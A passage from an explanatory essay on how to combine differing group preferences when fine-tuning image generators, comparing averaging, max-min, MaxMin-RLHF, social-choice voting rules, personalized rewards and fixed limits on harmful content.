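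The choice of base generator also affects personalized images. In the 60/40 example, fine-tuning with the pooled reward and a weak penalty gave 96% warm images. If a member of group B then asks for four candidates and keeps the one that fits her taste best, there is only a 15% chance that any of them is cool. With a generator that makes both kinds equally often, the chance is 94%. A base generator for personalized use should therefore keep its variety, even if that lowers its average score somewhat.

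A leaderboard doesn't have to choose an image for anybody, so it could show separate rankings for different tastes next to the overall one, provided that each is based on enough votes.

### Combining tastes in the 60/40 example

Suppose people say whether an image would satisfy them. The warm image satisfies members of group A with probability 0.9 and members of group B with probability 0.1. A compromise image with moderate colours satisfies members of each group with probability 0.55.

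| What people get | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Average | Less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm image | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Cool image | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Warm 60% of the time, cool 40% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Maximising the average favours the warm image. Compared with the compromise, each member of group A gains 0.35 and each member of group B loses 0.45, but group A is larger, so the average rises by 0.03. The max-min rule instead picks the compromise, because it is the image with the highest score for its least satisfied group.

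A lemma in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives the general pattern. If a change benefits everyone in the majority by some amount and harms everyone in the minority by the same amount, the average rises because the majority has more people. Max-min rejects the change if the minority is already worse off.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging is unfair in itself, because the training objective systematically disadvantages minorities. That seems too strong for a single image, since the average counts every person equally. If the people who lose on warmth win on other questions, the results may roughly balance out for them. The argument is much more convincing when the same people lose every time.

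Max-min has the opposite weakness because it doesn't account for group size. If group A were 99% of the population, the warm image would average 0.89, but max-min would still choose the compromise at 0.55. Its choice can also depend on a tiny group that dislikes nearly everything.

There are rules in between. One family scores an image by

$$\left(0.6\,a^{\rho} + 0.4\,b^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two groups' probabilities of being satisfied. With $\rho = 1$ this is the average, and as $\rho$ becomes very negative it approaches the lower of the two. The compromise wins for any $\rho$ below about 0.83, so in this example even a mild extra concern for the less satisfied group changes the result. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a family of this kind, with max-min as its extreme, to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. The paper points out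 that maximising the average can leave a group below an acceptable minimum even when every group's minimum could be met. Here, a minimum of 0.5 for each group would rule out the warm image and allow the compromise.

The last row of the table follows a different principle, proposed in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), that a model's output should reflect groups in proportion to their size. In this example, that does worse than the compromise on both measures because people often get the image meant for the other group. But it preserves distinctive images, and a city commissioning ten murals might well prefer six warm ones and four cool ones to ten compromises that nobody strongly dislikes.

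All of these rules depend on how satisfied people are, which ordinary pairwise votes don't show. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that one comparison per person isn't enough to tell which of two options is better under a more egalitarian rule, but that two are enough under mild conditions. It is more direct to ask people whether each image is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did with written answers, although some people accept more readily than others.

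### Showing several images

Most image generators can avoid the conflict by offering a choice. If a viewer sees one warm image and one cool one, and reacts to each independently, the chance that at least one satisfies them is

$$1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.91$$

for both groups, far better than any single image in the table.

The software has to choose the images as a set. The warm image and the compromise have the highest averages. Together they satisfy members of group A with probability 0.96 but members of group B with probability only 0.60, for an average of 0.81. The cool image has the lowest average of the three, yet it belongs in the best pair because it satisfies people whom the warm image doesn't. For this kind of task, Conitzer and colleagues recommend multi-winner voting rules, which choose a small set of options to represent the voters.

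Users can also state a preference once. Halpern and colleagues, who proposed pairwise calibrated rewards, suggest that a system could choose whichever of its few trained models best matches the user's stated preference. This needs no voting history, but it works only if the user can tell the options apart. Neither method helps with a mural, and showing several images takes more computation and more of the viewer's time.

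### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the max-min rule to fine-tuning language models. With a separate reward $r_g$ for each group, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\, r_g(x,c) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The method first infers the groups and their rewards with a form of expectation-maximisation that assigns each person to a single group. It then fine-tunes the model in a loop:

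1. It measures the average reward that the current model's output earns from each group.
2. It updates the model to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average.
3. It repeats both steps, so the group that gets priority can change during training.

The paper also proves that a single reward must fit some groups badly. The minimum error for a group grows as its tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the votes shrinks. In a test with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, a single reward predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equally large, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when that group was outnumbered ten to one.

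Chakraborty and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models on three pairs of artificial groups. For the minority group, the max-min model won between 56% and 60% of comparisons with the original model, while a model trained with a single reward on data split ten to one between the groups won about 45%. The fairer comparison is with a single-reward model trained on equal groups, which won between 52% and 54%, because the max-min model also seems to have been trained on equal groups. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a random error of about 7 points. The results show that the method can work on simple, planted differences, but they don't show how much it would help real people, and none of the tests used images.

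Small groups are also a problem in practice. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority worse as the minority's share of the data fell, and that this share had to be roughly 20% for the method to come close to parity. The same estimation error $s^2/n$ applies to groups, so a group with few votes has a poorly estimated reward, and optimising it may not help the group's members. The paper's remedy is to use everyone's votes to learn what the groups have in common. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

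A more basic difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Adding ten points to all of group B's Bradley-Terry scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged but make group A look worse off in step 2, and the method would then produce only warm images. Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the original generator, but that gain still depends on how consistently the group's members vote.

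### Rules from social choice

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their combination rule openly instead of leaving it to the loss function. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several outputs for each prompt, and developers combine the rankings with a chosen voting rule and train the reward model on the result. In another, developers train a model to predict each individual's ratings, apply it to a representative sample of people, and combine the predictions.

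The choice of rule can matter a great deal. An example of theirs, with pictures in place of letters, has 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Photograph | Painting | Drawing |
| 4 | Photograph | Drawing | Painting |
| 9 | Painting | Drawing | Photograph |
| 4 | Drawing | Photograph | Painting |
| 2 | Drawing | Painting | Photograph |

The drawing wins under Borda count, the rule that pooled reward training approximates. The photograph wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. The majority preferences form a cycle here, and the painting wins under ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority.

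Arrow's theorem shows that a rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options must copy one person's ranking if it always gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Every practical rule gives up one of these conditions, so a method isn't neutral just because it is called "social choice".

Rules also differ in how easily voters can manipulate them. Suppose one person would honestly rate an image 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6. The average is 5. If the first person says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to what they wanted. The median is 6 either way, so lying gains them nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a median-based reward-learning method that is approximately immune to such manipulation. But the median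 gives minorities little protection. If 60% of people rate the warm image 9 and 40% rate it 1, its median is 9, the same as if everyone had rated it 9.

Near-duplicates are a particular concern for generated images because one prompt can yield dozens of pictures that look almost the same. Under Borda count, extra copies of an image can change how the others rank. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a correction that gives each option less weight the more similar options there are. It works only if the developer's measure of similarity matches viewers' own sense of it.

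Another option is a maximal lottery, which chooses a random mixture that no other option or mixture beats on average. Suppose a majority prefers a photograph to a painting, a majority prefers the painting to a drawing, and a majority prefers the drawing to the photograph, all by the same margin. The lottery then shows each image a third of the time. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies a related idea, the Nash equilibrium, to diffusion models. Among methods that use only one comparison per person, maximal lotteries have nearly the best possible guarantee on average satisfaction. But they don't protect group B, because if one image wins a majority against every other, the lottery always picks it.

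Much of this work is recent theory about language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the connections between these methods and social choice as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". It also notes that a model trained on pooled votes from unrepresentative contractors reflects an implicit rule for combining those votes, not society's preferences. Applying a better rule to the same votes wouldn't make them representative.

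### Objections to personal rewards

These rules are unnecessary when an image has only one viewer, but a personal reward raises privacy problems. *Personalize at Test Time* acknowledges that choice histories and fitted weights may expose sensitive information, and someone's preferences about bodies or religious imagery plainly could. A partial solution is to keep the weights on the user's device. The server generates several candidates without identifying the user, and the device picks one. This protects the user's taste profile but not the prompts, and it rules out methods that steer generation towards their taste. It also doesn't protect the people whose votes trained the shared dimensions.

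Personalization may also narrow what people see. Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn that it can reinforce people's existing views, and they cite calls to limit how far it goes. The earlier work on calibrated rewards gives this as one reason to train a few rewards instead of one for each user. Neither measures the risk. A shared score also narrows output, by giving everyone the majority's favourite. The harm from personalization seems small for colours and brushwork, but the worry is more serious for what doctors or families look like. A system could make one image in four fall outside the user's profile, which would also show whether the profile is still right.

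Group labels can lead to stereotyping, including when they are used to set safety limits. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained a generator to adapt its limits on harmful content to a user profile. They invented 1,000 users with attributes such as age, gender, religion, and mental and physical health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer what each would tolerate. Human annotators' judgements of these preferences agreed well (0.83 after correction for chance), but that doesn't show that real people with these attributes would agree with them. A generator trained this way may restrict every religious user's images according to what a language model predicts religious people dislike. Asking people about their limits would be simpler and more accurate, and wouldn't require their medical history.

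The same system is open to the hardest objection, that personal taste might override limits on harmful content. Lei and colleagues let seven categories vary by user: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. If a user's profile allows a category, they treat the harmful image as the preferred one in training when the prompt describes it. Three other categories are the same for everyone: illegal content, infringement of intellectual property, and political content.

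They have a good case for some flexibility. A medical teacher needs accurate anatomy that a general filter might block, and a parent may want much stricter limits than other adults do. But they divide the categories by subjectivity, and who bears the harm matters more. A viewer can accept the risk of being shocked but can't consent to harassment on behalf of the person in the picture, and a hateful image can spread far beyond the user who requested it. Self-harm images raise a different problem, because the users most willing to see them may include those the images would hurt most.

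### Fixed limits and personal style

These objections suggest splitting the reward. A common part covers what nearly everyone wants, such as a correct number of fingers and a match with the prompt. A personal part covers style. Fixed limits apply before either of them:

$$\text{maximise } \; q(x,c) + w_u \cdot s(x,c) \quad \text{subject to } \; h_j(x,c) \le \tau_j \; \text{ for every } j$$

Here $q$ is the common quality score, $s$ contains only style dimensions, $h_j$ measures one kind of harm, and $\tau_j$ is the most of that harm the system allows.

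The limits need to be constraints rather than penalties, because a strong enough taste can outweigh any fixed penalty. If a harmful image loses 3 points for harm but gains 4 from someone's personal weights, it still gains a point overall. PAT, which splits the weights into population weights and a personal deviation, has the same problem. Its penalty discourages large deviations, but enough votes can cancel any part of the population's weights.

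Even a constraint works only as well as the model that measures harm, and optimisation tends to find that model's mistakes. A second detector that the optimiser never uses should therefore check the finished image. Style also isn't entirely separate from content, so optimising for a preference for pale, bright pictures might lighten people's skin as well as the background. Developers could test for this with matched pictures of people, as researchers already do with population rewards.

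### Who decides where the limits are

The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a non-negotiable minimum should come before preferences, and accepts that this rules out many things people want. But someone still has to define the minimum. Rastogi and colleagues showed with DIVE that people also disagree about what is harmful, so a fixed limit is another decision that one group makes for everyone.

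A max-min rule would give every group a veto, so random errors in the ratings could block many harmless images. Suppose that 30 groups each rate an image, and that each group's panel mistakenly rejects a harmless image 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, 79% of harmless images would get at least one rejection. Larger panels would reduce the problem, and so would requiring a second panel from the same group to confirm a rejection.

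The law already decides some cases, and for the rest companies currently choose who writes the rules. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen to represent the wider population, or letting the people affected elect representatives. *The urban right to AI* treats persistent neutral votes as a reason for more discussion, clearer criteria or restrictions on use. That also seems a sensible way to handle disputed limits, since developers can't use more training to find out what people haven't yet decided.

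Individual users could still adjust some limits in such a system. Letting them tighten their own limits is easy to justify because it imposes nothing on anyone else. Loosening them is harder to justify and might depend on the purpose. For example, a medical teacher could be allowed to see anatomical images that the default setting blocks. Limits that protect the people shown in an image should stay the same for everyone.
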